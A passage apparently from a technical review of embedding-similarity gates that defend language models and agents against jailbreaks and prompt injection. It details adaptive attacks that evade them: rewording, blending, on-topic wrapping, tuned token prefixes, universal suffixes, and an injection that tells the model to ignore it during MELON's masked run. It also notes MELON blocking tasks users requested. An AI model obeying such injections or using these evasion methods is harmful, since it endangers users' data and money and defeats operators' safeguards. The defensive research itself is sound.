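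A second embedding model, not trained for this purpose, reduces false alarms. If a new request is nearly identical to an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the trained model places it close enough to any earlier request. The first fragment of a new attack normally gets through because the store doesn't contain anything related yet.

TwinGate blocked at least one fragment in 77% of the attacks it had not seen in training, and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In the attacks it caught, the first block came on average between the second and third fragments. Replacing the trained model with a large general-purpose one made the results far worse.

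Sun and colleagues then tested attackers who knew how TwinGate worked. Each used CKA-Agent, an automated system that splits up a harmful request and adapts to the replies it gets.

| Attack | What the attacker could use | What the attacker changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | The model's replies | Nothing further | 0.99 |
| Standard attack | The defended system's replies | Nothing further | 0.09 |
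| Rewriting | The same, plus a second language model | The wording of every fragment | 0.16 |
| White-box gradient attack (GCG) | The trained model's exact weights and the embeddings of blocked requests | Tokens added to the end of each fragment | up to 0.18 |
| Blending | Knowledge of the design | Harmless text around the malicious text | 0.02 to 0.10 |

Allowing more attempts barely raised any of the attack success rates measured with the defence in place. TwinGate stores failed attempts too, which makes the next related request easier to catch.

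The white-box attack may have been weaker than it sounds. Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who moved each fragment as far as possible from requests that TwinGate had blocked, but TwinGate compares a new request with all earlier ones, including the attacker's own fragments that got through. Moving fragments further than the threshold required may also have made them less useful.

An attacker could also get past TwinGate by making a malicious request look nearly identical to one it has already allowed. The researchers tried this only by blending in harmless text, and did not use gradients against the untrained model that makes this comparison. A white-box attacker might therefore do better than 0.18, the best result of the attacks they tried.

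Their two theorems don't supply such a limit either. One bounds the number of fragments that can avoid each other's neighbourhoods by

(2R / arccos τ)^d,

where R is the angular radius of the region of useful requests, τ is the similarity threshold and d is the number of dimensions in that region. With R = 30° and τ = 0.9, the bound is 5 fragments in two dimensions but more than 4,000 in ten. The other theorem concludes that finding each further fragment gets exponentially harder, but it assumes that suitable texts are spread evenly. If each earlier fragment ruled out half the candidates, finding a fifth would take about 16 random tries, which is not much of an obstacle.

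An attacker could poison a store that updates itself, for example by planting requests designed to make TwinGate block honest users. Sun and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew exactly which harmless requests were coming, and the false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%. Vigil and Rebuff can also add prompts to their stores automatically, but Gakh and Bahsi turned this off during their tests.

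### Rewording jailbreaks until the lookup misses them

GuardrailAgent, built by Chang and colleagues, first checks a prompt's similarity to stored examples. A language model then compares the prompt with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks, and a third check examines the target model's answer. When the third check catches an attack the others missed, the system adds the prompt to its store. Starting from an empty store, it learned to detect 80% of jailbreaks after about 90 attack prompts.

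In the synonym test, the attacker saw the lookup's similarity score after each round but did not use the second check's verdict or the target model's reply. The target was ChatGLM3-6B, a small model with weak safety training.

| Share of 1,440 jailbreak prompts | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the similarity lookup | at least 6.9% | 16.1% |
| Passed the whole input filter | 6.9% | 3.3% |
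| Produced a jailbreak | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Chang and colleagues don't report what share of the original prompts passed the lookup. It must be at least 6.9%, the share that passed the whole filter, because a prompt has to pass the lookup to pass the filter. Up to 20 rounds of rewording therefore raised the share that passed the lookup by at most nine percentage points.

The fall from 4.9% to 1.4% has two causes of similar size. After rewording, fewer than half as many prompts passed the input filter, apparently because the second check detected the reworded ones more easily. Of the prompts that passed, about 42% worked, compared with about 71% before rewording.

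The test also understates how often a real attacker would succeed. An attacker with both versions of a prompt could send the original whenever it passed and the reworded version only when it didn't, and would succeed at least 4.9% of the time. The 1.4% figure assumes the attacker always sends the reworded version, even when the original would have passed.

In another test, Chang and colleagues left the wording of each jailbreak unchanged and added standard injection phrases to the end, hoping to confuse the language model that runs the input filter. This did not work as intended, but the most effective addition lowered detection from 93.1% to 85.9%. They attribute the drop to the extra text making the prompts less similar to the stored attacks and known strategies. They do not report how many of the prompts that got through produced a jailbreak.

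### Whether evasion weakens the attack

Embedding-similarity gates should arguably resist paraphrasing. If an embedding captures meaning, an attacker can move a prompt far from known attacks only by changing its meaning, and the changed prompt may no longer work. Synonyms barely change the meaning, so moving even a few prompts took many substitutions, and each one risked damaging the attack.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an attack on semantic caches, which save a chatbot's answers and reuse one when a new question has a similar embedding. An attacker can plant a false answer under a question close to the one a victim will ask. The attacker can't evade a defence by making the planted question less similar to the victim's, because the cache retrieves answers by similarity. The paper's defence checks whether removing part of the planted question brings the rest much closer to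 the victim's. Even an attacker who knew the victim's question and used gradients against this defence succeeded only 8.7% of the time, down from 58.7% without it.

A prompt injection works if it gets the model to act, and a model can obey an instruction that resembles no known attack. Any effect lost in rewording the injection depends on how the attacker rewords it.

Chang and colleagues' other results support this. TAP and a similar search called PAIR revise a jailbreak until it works on the target model, without trying to evade a filter. GuardrailAgent detected 78% of TAP's prompts and 76% of PAIR's, but nearly all prompts built from fixed templates. About 74 of the roughly 88 prompts in the original set that escaped detection came from TAP and PAIR. Their search for working jailbreaks also produced varied wordings, which the stored examples covered poorly.

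Biswas found no sign that the injections a detector misses are weaker to begin with. Before any rewriting, the injections that two trained classifiers missed worked on small open models 38% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for those they caught. So the drop in effectiveness he measured after rewriting probably came from the rewriting itself.

He also found that an attacker can lower the score without changing the instruction. One classifier gave an instruction an attack probability of 0.600 when surrounded by meaningless padding, and 0.007 when surrounded by the same amount of ordinary, coherent text. Any similarity gate that embeds a whole passage also scores the surrounding text.

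In the TwinGate tests, adapting to the defence by rewriting every fragment raised attack success from 0.09 to 0.16, and the gradient attack raised it to 0.18. Unlike Chang and colleagues' synonym search, CKA-Agent kept working towards a useful answer while a separate method changed the wording.

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that uses a language model to rewrite failed injections. If a defence detects the injection, the language model makes it less conspicuous. If the injection gets through but the target model ignores it, the language model makes it more forceful. They report that this attacker got past many current defences, but they did not test it against a similarity lookup.

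The 1.4% therefore reflects the synonym search more than the gate. Attacks would probably lose some of their effect even with a better search. Gakh and Bahsi noticed a similar loss in the two styles that their lookups missed most often, swapped letters and repeated characters, which were less reliable and sometimes needed many attempts. But every attack in their dataset had worked at least once, and more than a third of the attacks in those two styles still got past Vigil's lookup.

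### From jailbreaks to prompt injection

GuardrailAgent and TwinGate both defend against jailbreaks, so their results apply only partly to prompt injection. Jailbreaks often rely on an elaborate role or scenario. That framing makes them work and also makes them resemble one another, so rewording the prompt to remove it weakens the attack considerably. An injection that asks an assistant to forward an email doesn't need a cover story to get around safety training, because the request is harmless in itself. Rewording probably weakens this kind of attack less, and its text has less in common with stored jailbreaks.

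TwinGate's results are the least applicable to indirect prompt injection. TwinGate relies on an attacker sending several related questions and collecting the answers. An indirect injection is often a single planted text, so there may be no earlier fragments to compare it with. An attacker could spread an instruction over several documents, but Sun and colleagues did not test that.

Gakh and Bahsi's detection rates are the most relevant to a database of known attacks because they come from real prompt injections and real lookups. But their attacker typed directly to the model and did not use the lookup's score to adjust the attacks. ZEDD was tested on indirect injections in emails, also without an adaptive attacker. None of these studies measures how often an injection inside a document could get past a lookup when the attacker can see the lookup's score and checks that the injected instruction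 still works.

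## Gates that compare content with the user's task

A task-relevance gate keeps only text that resembles the user's task, so the attacker has to raise a similarity score instead of lowering one.

A gate that compares content with the user's task needs no list of known attacks. If the user asks how long to boil an egg, the cooking page's injected line telling AI readers to advertise saucepans has little to do with the question, whatever style the attacker writes it in. But the attacker can often guess the task. Someone whose assistant opens a page about boiled eggs probably has a question about boiled eggs, so the attacker can word the injection to match.

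### Selecting the most relevant sentences

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) describes a relevance filter for systems in which a language model answers questions from fetched documents. The filter removes text before the model reads it.

MINE first cuts the fetched text into spans. It splits at the ends of sentences and merges neighbouring sentences until each span has at least 50 characters. An embedding model then produces a unit embedding, meaning one scaled to length 1, for the question and for every span. MINE looks for the set of spans S that maximises

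relevance(S) − α × scatter(S).

To score a set, MINE averages the embeddings of its spans and scales the average to length 1. If m is the result and q is the question's embedding, then

relevance(S) = −½ log(1 − cos(q, m)²).

This is a formula for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It holds when the two quantities follow a joint bell curve. For positive similarities, it is cosine similarity on a stretched scale, so 0.5 becomes 0.14, 0.7 becomes 0.34 and 0.9 becomes 0.83.

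The second term is the average squared distance of the spans from m:

scatter(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ ‖eᵢ − m‖².

Here eᵢ is the embedding of span i. A set that mixes unrelated subjects has high scatter, and α, which Phan and colleagues set to 0.4, determines how much scatter counts against the set.

In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, the question is q = (1, 0). The cooking page has two legitimate spans, a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and an injected span, c = (0, 1). The pair a and b scores 0.34, a and c score 0.03, and b and c score 0.01, so a filter that keeps two spans keeps the legitimate ones. If the attacker surrounds the instruction with enough text about eggs to move its embedding to (0.70, 0.71), the injected span scores 0.41 when paired with a, and the filter drops b instead.

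With n spans there are 2ⁿ possible sets, too many to compare. MINE instead starts with equal weights for all spans, adjusts them in 20 small steps that increase the overall score, and keeps the spans with the largest weights. It keeps 5 spans from a short text and 40 from a long one and lists the most relevant first, and the prompt restricts the model to answering from them. Because there is no fixed threshold, an injected span is kept if it outranks enough of the legitimate ones, so the difficulty of the attack depends on the rest of the document.

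Phan and colleagues tested MINE on three open models, using five fixed styles of injection and 694 questions, each with a short passage and a long version averaging 4,032 words. On the long documents, attack success never exceeded 3.31% for any combination of model and style, and each model's average was between 0.43% and 1.56%. The filter did little harm when there was no attack. For example, it lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on short passages from 92.51% to 92.22%.

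The scatter penalty accounts for much of this result. On the smallest model, average attack success on short passages was 11.96% without the penalty and 0.46% with it, although the researchers chose α on the same questions. A simpler filter, which only kept the five spans most similar to the question, had an attack success rate of 7.64% on Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 0.55% for MINE. Some of the fixed injections were apparently close enough to the question to rank among the five most similar spans but differed from the other spans.

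Comparing passages only with one another works less reliably. RAGDefender, a filter designed to remove planted misinformation, groups passages by the similarity of their embeddings and ignores the question. With RAGDefender, average attack success on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 70.49% to 52.28% on short passages but rose from 75.53% to 80.95% on long ones. But on InjecAgent, a benchmark that places injections in the results of an agent's tools, RAGDefender cut attack success from more than 96% to below 1% on both models tested, slightly better than MINE. Phan and colleagues explain that a tool's result is often a short structured record, in which an injected field is the only outlier.

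### An attacker who knows how MINE works

Phan and colleagues also designed an attack that assumes the attacker knows MINE's algorithm and all its settings. The attacker wraps the instruction in text on the document's subject, in a form that MINE's splitter cannot separate from it, and puts one such span at each end of the document. The researchers ran every defence on the same poisoned documents, with Llama-3.1-70B as the model. The table gives their results to the nearest percentage point.

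| Defence | Accuracy, short | Attack success, short | Accuracy, long | Attack success, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 90% | 3% | 99% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in the data | 40% | 61% | 3% | 98% |
| Warning about malicious content | 26% | 80% | 3% | 98% |
| Repeating the question after the data | 80% | 16% | 59% | 40% |
| RAGDefender | 29% | 41% | 30% | 57% |
| MELON | 10% | 17% | 1% | 9% |
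| INDIRECT-PIA, a trained detector | 6% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| MINE | 85% | 5% | 65% | 23% |

Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence under this attack. They set no numerical standard for "usable", but they mean that the system still answers most questions correctly while stopping most attacks. INDIRECT-PIA stopped every attack, and MELON stopped more than MINE on long documents, but both left the model unable to answer most questions. On short passages, repeating the question after the data arguably meets the same standard. MINE also let the attack succeed on nearly one in four long documents, a rate many operators would reject.

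The attack was built to beat MINE, so the other rows show how well those defences handle on-topic injections, not an attacker who adapts to them. MINE's 23.20% comes from a single attack design, and a longer search might raise it. The rate may be higher on long documents partly because MINE keeps 40 spans instead of 5, which gives a disguised span a better chance of being kept.

### Moving a text closer to a question

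A search system that fetches the documents closest to a question is a kind of relevance gate. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (January 2026) measured how easily an attacker can get through such a gate. For each question, they added one malicious text to one of 11 standard document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. When the text contained only the attacker's instructions, it was never among the five documents closest to the question.

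They then put a short string of tokens, ten by default, in front of the instructions. A search procedure chose the tokens to maximise

cos(e(q), e(t + d)),

where q is the question, t the string and d the attacker's instructions. The procedure samples many strings, keeps the ones that score best and samples more like them. It needs the question and access to the embedding model, but no gradients and no view of the other documents. With OpenAI's smaller embedding model, this cost $0.21 per question. In most of the collections, the malicious text then reached the top five almost every time.

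In a test of eight embedding models on a collection of financial questions, the attack came close to perfect retrieval against all of them, including the larger and newer ones. Competition from genuine documents mattered more than the model's size or age. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the fifth-closest genuine document had an average similarity to the question of about 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. MINE also ranks texts against one another, so it should be harder to beat when a document has many highly relevant sentences.

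A defender could reword the question before making any comparison, so that a text tuned to the original wording no longer matches it closely. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested this with five automatic rewordings of each question. They measured recall, the share of questions for which the malicious text ranked in the top five. Recall fell by less than 10% in most collections and stayed above 90% in eight of the 11. The large exception was TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers, where it dropped to about 44%. On MS MARCO, recall fell only from 69.8% to 67.9%, although the paper describes that drop as large too.

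An attacker who expects the question to be reworded can tune the string to the average embedding of several rewordings. Chang, Bao and colleagues did this, then tested on rewordings they had not used in the search. They report that recall recovered in every collection, reaching 79.1% on MS MARCO, higher than with no defence. The string evidently moves the text towards the question's meaning, which rewording leaves mostly intact.

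Hiding the choice of embedding model may help more than rewording the question. Strings tuned on a small Qwen model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the system used an OpenAI model. But strings tuned on the OpenAI model succeeded 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Re-ranking results with a second model or combining embeddings with keyword search might also stop some attacks, but the experiments didn't test either.

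Passing the gate did not guarantee control of the model. In one test, a single agent running on GPT-4o fetched the malicious email every time but ran the attacker's code in only 2% to 4% of trials. When several agents shared the work, the code ran in 72% to 80% of trials, possibly because the agent that ran it received it from another agent and never saw the email.

These strings raised the similarity of a whole document. MINE embeds each span separately, so a string in one span would not change the embedding of an instruction in another. The attack on MINE therefore had to keep the instruction and its on-topic wrapping in the same span.

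### Comparing actions with the task hidden

*MELON* detects an injection from what the agent does after reading it. If an agent is following an injected instruction, its next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request, so running the agent again without the request should produce the same action.

Each time the agent proposes tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment, MELON holds them back. It gives the same model all the tool results so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising the text. MELON stores any tool calls this masked run produces, converts the calls from both runs into short descriptions, and embeds them. If c is a call from the real run and H is the set of stored calls, MELON stops the agent when

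max { cos(e(c), e(h)) : h in H } > 0.8.

MELON keeps tool calls from earlier masked runs because the real run may finish part of the user's task before following the injected instructions. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the message text.

MELON flags an attack when the runs with and without the user's task are highly similar, because this means that removing the task made no difference. To evade detection, an attacker has to make the two runs behave differently.

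The original tests used 629 attack cases from AgentDojo and four fixed styles of injection. MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24% on GPT-4o, and from 28.50% to 1.27% on Llama-3.3-70B. However, it also reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack, from 80.41% to 68.04%. The masked run roughly doubled the number of model calls.

The similarity threshold hardly affected these results. On GPT-4o, with the most effective of the four styles, attack success stayed between 0.95% and 1.11% for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. It rose far more, to 17.33%, when MELON compared the agent's full replies instead of only its tool calls. Tool calls from the two runs apparently tend to match either closely or not at all, so an attacker gains little by rewording a call and much more by changing what happens in the masked run.

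The paper's title calls the defence "provable". The proof covers a version that averages the results of n masked runs, each with a different neutral request. If the average similarity under attack is μ and the threshold is θ, the chance of missing an attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 runs, the bound is about 0.0003. It assumes that errors are independent across runs and that μ > θ. An attacker who keeps the injected action out of the masked runs pushes μ below θ, and the proof then guarantees no protection.

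### What adaptive attacks did to MELON

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON in this way. On Llama-3.3-70B, their automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the real run. With full knowledge of MELON, the search soon found a way to do this deliberately, using an injection that instructs the model to ignore it if the model is only summarising. This produced the 95% success rate mentioned earlier. Human testers found another 69 injections that worked.

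Other adaptive attacks have been less successful. *APEX* (2026) tests MELON on part of a benchmark in which an attacker controls some of the agents' tools. The attack success rate rose from 12.5% with the original attacks to 29.5% with adaptive ones. *ROPE* (2026) uses the attacker from *AutoDojo*, which doesn't know which defence it faces, and reports much lower success rates against MELON than Nasr and colleagues found. The benchmarks, models and search budgets differ, so these results don't show how much of the gap comes from the attacker knowing the defence.

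Some attacks get past MELON without adaptation because it checks only tool calls. Its developers examined 66 attacks that got past it and found that in 73% the attacker's goal required only a written reply, such as one persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

### A score that is mostly a model's judgement

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SIEVE*, check an agent's actions against a plan. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a set of expected tool calls and records where the values in each call should come from. An action that matches the plan exactly goes ahead. For any other action, SIEVE computes

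score = 0.7 × C + 0.1 × E + 0.1 × P + 0.1 × (1 − R).

C is a language model's rating of whether the user's task requires the action, P is the reliability of the source of the information, and R is the risk of the tool. Only E uses embeddings. It equals (cos + 1)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity between the user's request and the agent's stated reason for the action. SIEVE approves an action that scores at least 0.8, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between.

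SIEVE is mainly a language model acting as a judge, because the model's rating, C, largely decides the outcome. If C is 0, the other terms add up to at most 0.3 and SIEVE blocks the action. If C is 1, the score is at least 0.7, so SIEVE either approves the action or asks the user. Raising the cosine similarity between embeddings from 0 to 1 adds only 0.05 to the score.

Against fixed attacks on AgentDojo, SIEVE and MELON both kept average attack success below 0.4%, but agents under attack completed 86.43% of users' tasks with SIEVE and only 43.76% with MELON.

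Liang and colleagues also ran a white-box test on a second benchmark, AgentLure. They gave a language model the user's task, SIEVE's scoring rule and threshold, and a record of how SIEVE had handled the original injection. The model rewrote each injection once to make the attacker's action look relevant and necessary, without changing the action. Successful attacks rose from 19 to 24 out of 320 (5.94% to 7.5%).

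The increase is small, but one rewrite is a weak attack, since nearly all the successes in Jain and colleagues' contests came after the first round. The test is also poor evidence about embeddings, because the attacker mainly had to persuade a language model.

### When the attacker's goal fits the task

All 19 of the original attacks that beat SIEVE worked the same way. The user had asked the agent to carry out a task described somewhere else, such as in an email, a calendar event or a document, and the attacker had replaced the description. In one case, the user asked the agent to follow the action item in an event called "Introductory Meeting", which the attacker had replaced with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. The agent shared the file, and SIEVE approved the action because the user had asked the agent to follow the event's instructions.

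MELON makes the opposite mistake in this situation. On GPT-4o, it stopped nine (9.28%) of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. The masked run finds the same list and starts the same jobs, so the two runs match whether or not an attacker has edited the list. MELON's developers argue that these alarms are justified because following unchecked instructions is dangerous, but users would probably object to having a task they requested blocked when there was no attack.

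Attackers can also seek out this overlap. In *AdapTools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents often resisted injections because the attacker's chosen tool had nothing to do with the user's task. Their attack therefore picks a harmful tool that suits the task, such as a money transfer when the user is dealing with payments, and also adapts the wording. They report that MELON and another detector each reduced the attack's success by only about half. In its original tests, which used fixed injections, MELON had reduced success by more than 90%.

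Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice in a plumber's email, and an attacker has changed the account number. The false invoice is as close to the task as the real one, so a filter like MINE would rank them about equally, and any threshold high enough to block the false one would almost certainly block the real one too. A check on the agent's actions would allow the payment because the user asked for it.

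In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) train models to ignore instructions in untrusted data. Their definition of prompt injection excludes instructions that the model should follow because they fit the user's request. This exclusion gives the training a clear goal, but operators whose users want such instructions followed still need another safeguard.

Liang and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot tell a genuine instruction from the attacker's replacement from its record alone, without an authenticated copy or other independent evidence. Even the user may not know which is real. For the invoice, that evidence could simply be an account number the plumber gave the user in person.

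## Why similar vectors do not mean similar instructions

The plumber's two invoices show that texts with nearly identical embeddings can have very different effects on a model. An embedding mainly records what a text is about, but a gate has to predict what a model will do after reading it. Closeness between vectors is a poor guide to that behaviour for several reasons.

### Meaning and effect

Developers usually train an embedding model to give nearby vectors to pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. They do not train it on how another language model responds to those texts. Two passages about invoices therefore tend to get similar vectors whether or not either would make an assistant send money.

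Damianakis and Psounis distinguish an injection's request (what the attacker wants done) from its construction (how the text gets a model to comply). An injection might, for example, imitate a trusted source or give the model a reason to obey. They point out that a general-purpose embedding model places texts by topic and meaning, and that these need not match the texts' construction. An attacker can change the topic and much of the wording while keeping the construction the same.

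They also measured how well embeddings capture the way an attack is constructed. They embedded 4,663 attack templates, grouped them by similarity without labels, and compared the groups with their own classification of the attacks. When they instructed the embedding model to represent a prompt's construction instead of its request, the agreement was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. The same model did clearly worse without that instruction, which ordinary similarity gates don't use. Sun and colleagues had to train their own embedding model for TwinGate because of a related problem.

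Even texts with the same meaning can affect a model differently. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) describes a search for rewordings of a question that led a model to answer wrongly, although the passage it had to use contained the answer. In one case, MiniMax M2.1 read a passage about an earthquake in South Korea. It named the right fault when asked for the "initial suspected cause", but when asked for the "leading theory for what triggered" the earthquake, it replied that it could not answer from the passage.

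Across five closed models and three sets of questions, the stronger of two search methods turned between 10% and 70% of correct answers wrong, using only rewordings that a judge accepted as equivalent. On one small open model, adding at most three tokens to the end of the question made 81.5% of the correct answers in one set wrong. The search kept the most damaging rewording it found, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures, but an attacker would search in the same way. The study concerns wrong answers, not prompt injection, and mostly uses small models. Still, it suggests that even an embedding that captured meaning perfectly would not fully predict a text's effect on a model.

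### Close vectors, different meanings

The same study shows how often texts with close vectors can differ in meaning. Some of the search methods try thousands of candidate rewordings, too many for a language model to check them all. Sharma and colleagues therefore used cosine similarity, which takes less compute, during the search and kept only candidates that scored above a set limit. A language model then judged whether the original question and the reworded one each entailed the other. Sharma and colleagues tried several limits with one attack, a version of GCG that replaces words within the question.

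| Cosine limit | Gemma 3 1B: seemed to work | Gemma 3 1B: also judged equivalent | Llama 3.2 1B: seemed to work | Llama 3.2 1B: also judged equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 15.4% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 7.1% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 92.3% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

At a similarity limit of 0.75, the judge rejected 93.3% of the attacks that had seemed to work on Gemma and 84.6% of those on Llama. Even at 0.99, it rejected three-quarters of them on Gemma and four-fifths on Llama. One of the paper's sample attacks changes "number of shares" to "number per share", which has nearly the same words but a different meaning.

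These percentages would be much lower for ordinary pairs of similar sentences, because the search was looking for wordings that changed the model's answer, and changing the question is an easy way to do that. An attacker's search against a similarity gate favours changes in meaning in the same way. The test was also small, and the percentages look like fractions of about 15 questions per setting, all from one dataset. The judge was reasonably reliable, agreeing with each of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

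A text can therefore clear a task-relevance gate with a very high threshold and still contain a request for something the user never wanted, while a harmless message can be very close to an attack stored in a stored-example gate.

### Dilution by surrounding text

An instruction inside a long document can be hard to detect even if it matches a stored attack exactly. Let u be the embedding of the instruction and v the embedding of the rest of the document, both scaled to length 1. Suppose the rest of the document is unrelated to the instruction, so that cos(u, v) = 0, and that it has k times the instruction's weight in the average. The embedding of the whole document is then

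e = (u + k × v) / (1 + k),

and its similarity to the stored attack is

cos(e, u) = 1 / √(1 + k²).

With no surrounding text, k is 0 and the similarity is 1. When the surrounding text has four times the instruction's weight, k is 4 and the similarity falls to 1/√17, or about 0.24. The instruction has not changed, and a model given the document may be just as likely to follow it.

In practice, unrelated texts often have a similarity well above 0. If cos(u, v) = c, the formula becomes

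cos(e, u) = (1 + k × c) / √(1 + k² + 2 × k × c).

For c = 0.7 and k = 4, this gives about 0.80, while the same document without the instruction scores 0.70. The gate has to separate these scores, but ordinary differences between documents could easily be larger than this gap of about 0.10. The formulas are only approximate for real embedding models because, although many average the vectors of a text's tokens, each token's vector already depends on the tokens around it.

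Splitting the document into spans, as MINE does, brings the similarity back to 1 when the instruction has a span to itself, however long the document is. But an attacker can lower it to 0.71 by adding an equal weight of unrelated text to the same span, and a splitter that cuts the instruction in two may leave neither half close to the stored attack.

Splitting also depends on comparing the right features. One of Munirathinam's detectors cuts a document into overlapping windows and looks for one whose features differ from the surrounding text. He tested it on 50 business documents, 30 of which contained a reworded injection in the same tone as the rest of the document. The detector caught none of the 30 and wrongly flagged two of the 20 clean documents. Its features seem to describe style more than meaning, so comparing embeddings might have worked better.

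Biswas measured how surrounding text affects detectors that are trained classifiers rather than similarity gates. He used them to score harmlessly worded instructions that would change the form of a model's answer, both alone and inside ordinary documents.

| Detector | Average attack probability, instruction alone | Average attack probability, inside a document |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 |
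| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 0.049 | 0.003 |

All three scores inside a document are close to zero, but not for the same reason. ProtectAI-v2 often detected the instructions on their own but missed them inside the document. Length alone doesn't explain this drop, since meaningless padding did not cause one. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed the instructions in both cases, so the surrounding text made no difference.

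A fixed threshold chosen on standalone prompts can also fail when an injection is surrounded by other text. Biswas asked a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge whether each input contained an injection. The model gave a document with this kind of injection a higher score than a clean one about 91% of the time, but it missed 80.5% of the injections when the threshold had been chosen on standalone prompts. A similarity gate could fail in the same way if its operator chose a threshold on short messages and then used it on documents.

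### Making unrelated texts look close

An attacker can also construct a text that a model scores as similar to another text with an unrelated meaning. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) calls such texts semantic collisions. Earlier attacks on language systems mostly made small changes that kept a text's meaning but altered the model's output, whereas collisions change the meaning and keep the output.

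Their method needs full access to the model. It treats each position in the text as a mixture of all possible words, uses gradients to adjust the mixtures until the similarity rises, and then picks real words that come close to the result. It repeats these steps until the score stops improving. This often produces nonsense, which a filter for unnatural text could catch. A variant that produces more fluent text therefore maximises

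(1 − β) × similarity + β × log P(text),

where P is the probability that a language model assigns to the text and β sets how much fluency counts.

The models classified the collisions as paraphrases of unrelated questions with 97% confidence on average. Inserting collisions into irrelevant documents moved the documents' median search rank from 1,000 to about 10. In a system that suggests replies to messages, the unrestricted collisions ranked first 99% of the time and the fluent ones 86%. The models were from 2020, and some scored the two texts together instead of comparing separate embeddings. Chang, Bao and colleagues found the same weakness in newer embedding models, without using gradients.

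### A direction that all texts share

A collision works for one target text, but some strings change the similarity of almost any text they are added to. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, traced this to the way embeddings are distributed. Embeddings of length 1 lie on a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. In the models tested, they crowd into a band around one average direction instead of spreading evenly over the sphere, so even unrelated texts have similar embeddings.

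The table gives average cosine similarities for pairs of different Wikipedia entries and for entries paired with a simplified version of themselves.

| Embedding model | Different entries | Entry and its simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.97 |

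The effect of a 0.75 threshold therefore depends on the model. The threshold is far above the score of a typical unrelated pair with nomic-embed-text-v1, but below that score with Qwen2.5-0.5B.

A suffix that pushes a text's embedding towards the average direction shared by all texts makes it more similar to nearly every other embedding. Other suffixes move the embedding away from its original position, so it is no longer similar to the embedding of the text's paraphrase. The attacker can find such a suffix once and reuse it on any text.

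The size of the effect varies. On sentence-t5-base, the best suffix raised the average similarity between unrelated texts from 0.71 to 0.79, which would rarely be enough to clear a high threshold. The suffixes that lower similarity had a larger effect. They reduced the average similarity between an entry and its simplified version by 0.07 to 0.14 on four of the models, and from 0.97 to 0.34 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Qwen2.5-0.5B may have been so easy to disrupt because it is a general language model adapted to produce embeddings.

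Liang, Sun and colleagues then attacked classifiers trained on embeddings to recognise harmful text. With the suffixes added, the classifiers did little better than guessing. Some suffixes also worked on embedding models other than the one used to find them. In one test on a larger model, a classifier's chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one fell from 86% to 59%.

They propose a simple repair, which is to estimate the average embedding ē from a large sample of texts, subtract it from every embedding, and scale the result back to length 1:

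ẽ(x) = (e(x) − ē) / ‖e(x) − ē‖.

In an invented three-dimensional example, two unrelated texts have the embeddings a = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and b = (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.64, all of it due to the first number, which every text shares. A suffix that moves a to (0.96, 0.28, 0) raises the similarity to 0.77. If the average embedding is (0.8, 0, 0), subtracting it from both embeddings makes the first number of b zero, so their similarity is 0 with or without the suffix.

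In tests on sentence-t5-base, the repair removed most or all of the damage the suffixes had done to the classifiers. It also improved their accuracy on ordinary text, and it needs no retraining. An operator who adopted it would have to choose a new threshold, because the scores of unrelated texts would fall. The tests used existing suffixes, so an attacker who knows about the repair might find others that still work. The repair also does not address dilution or the difference between a text's topic and its effect.

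### Embeddings still resist rewording better than word filters

Despite these weaknesses, comparing embeddings usually handles paraphrase better than keyword matching does. *RIPA* (2026), a study of injections against robots that take commands from a language model, found that replacing a single verb was enough to get an instruction past a keyword filter. It recommends adding a comparison with the embeddings of known injections. Its untested prediction that this would catch paraphrases whatever their wording is too optimistic, given how many attacks with swapped letters got past Vigil's lookup.

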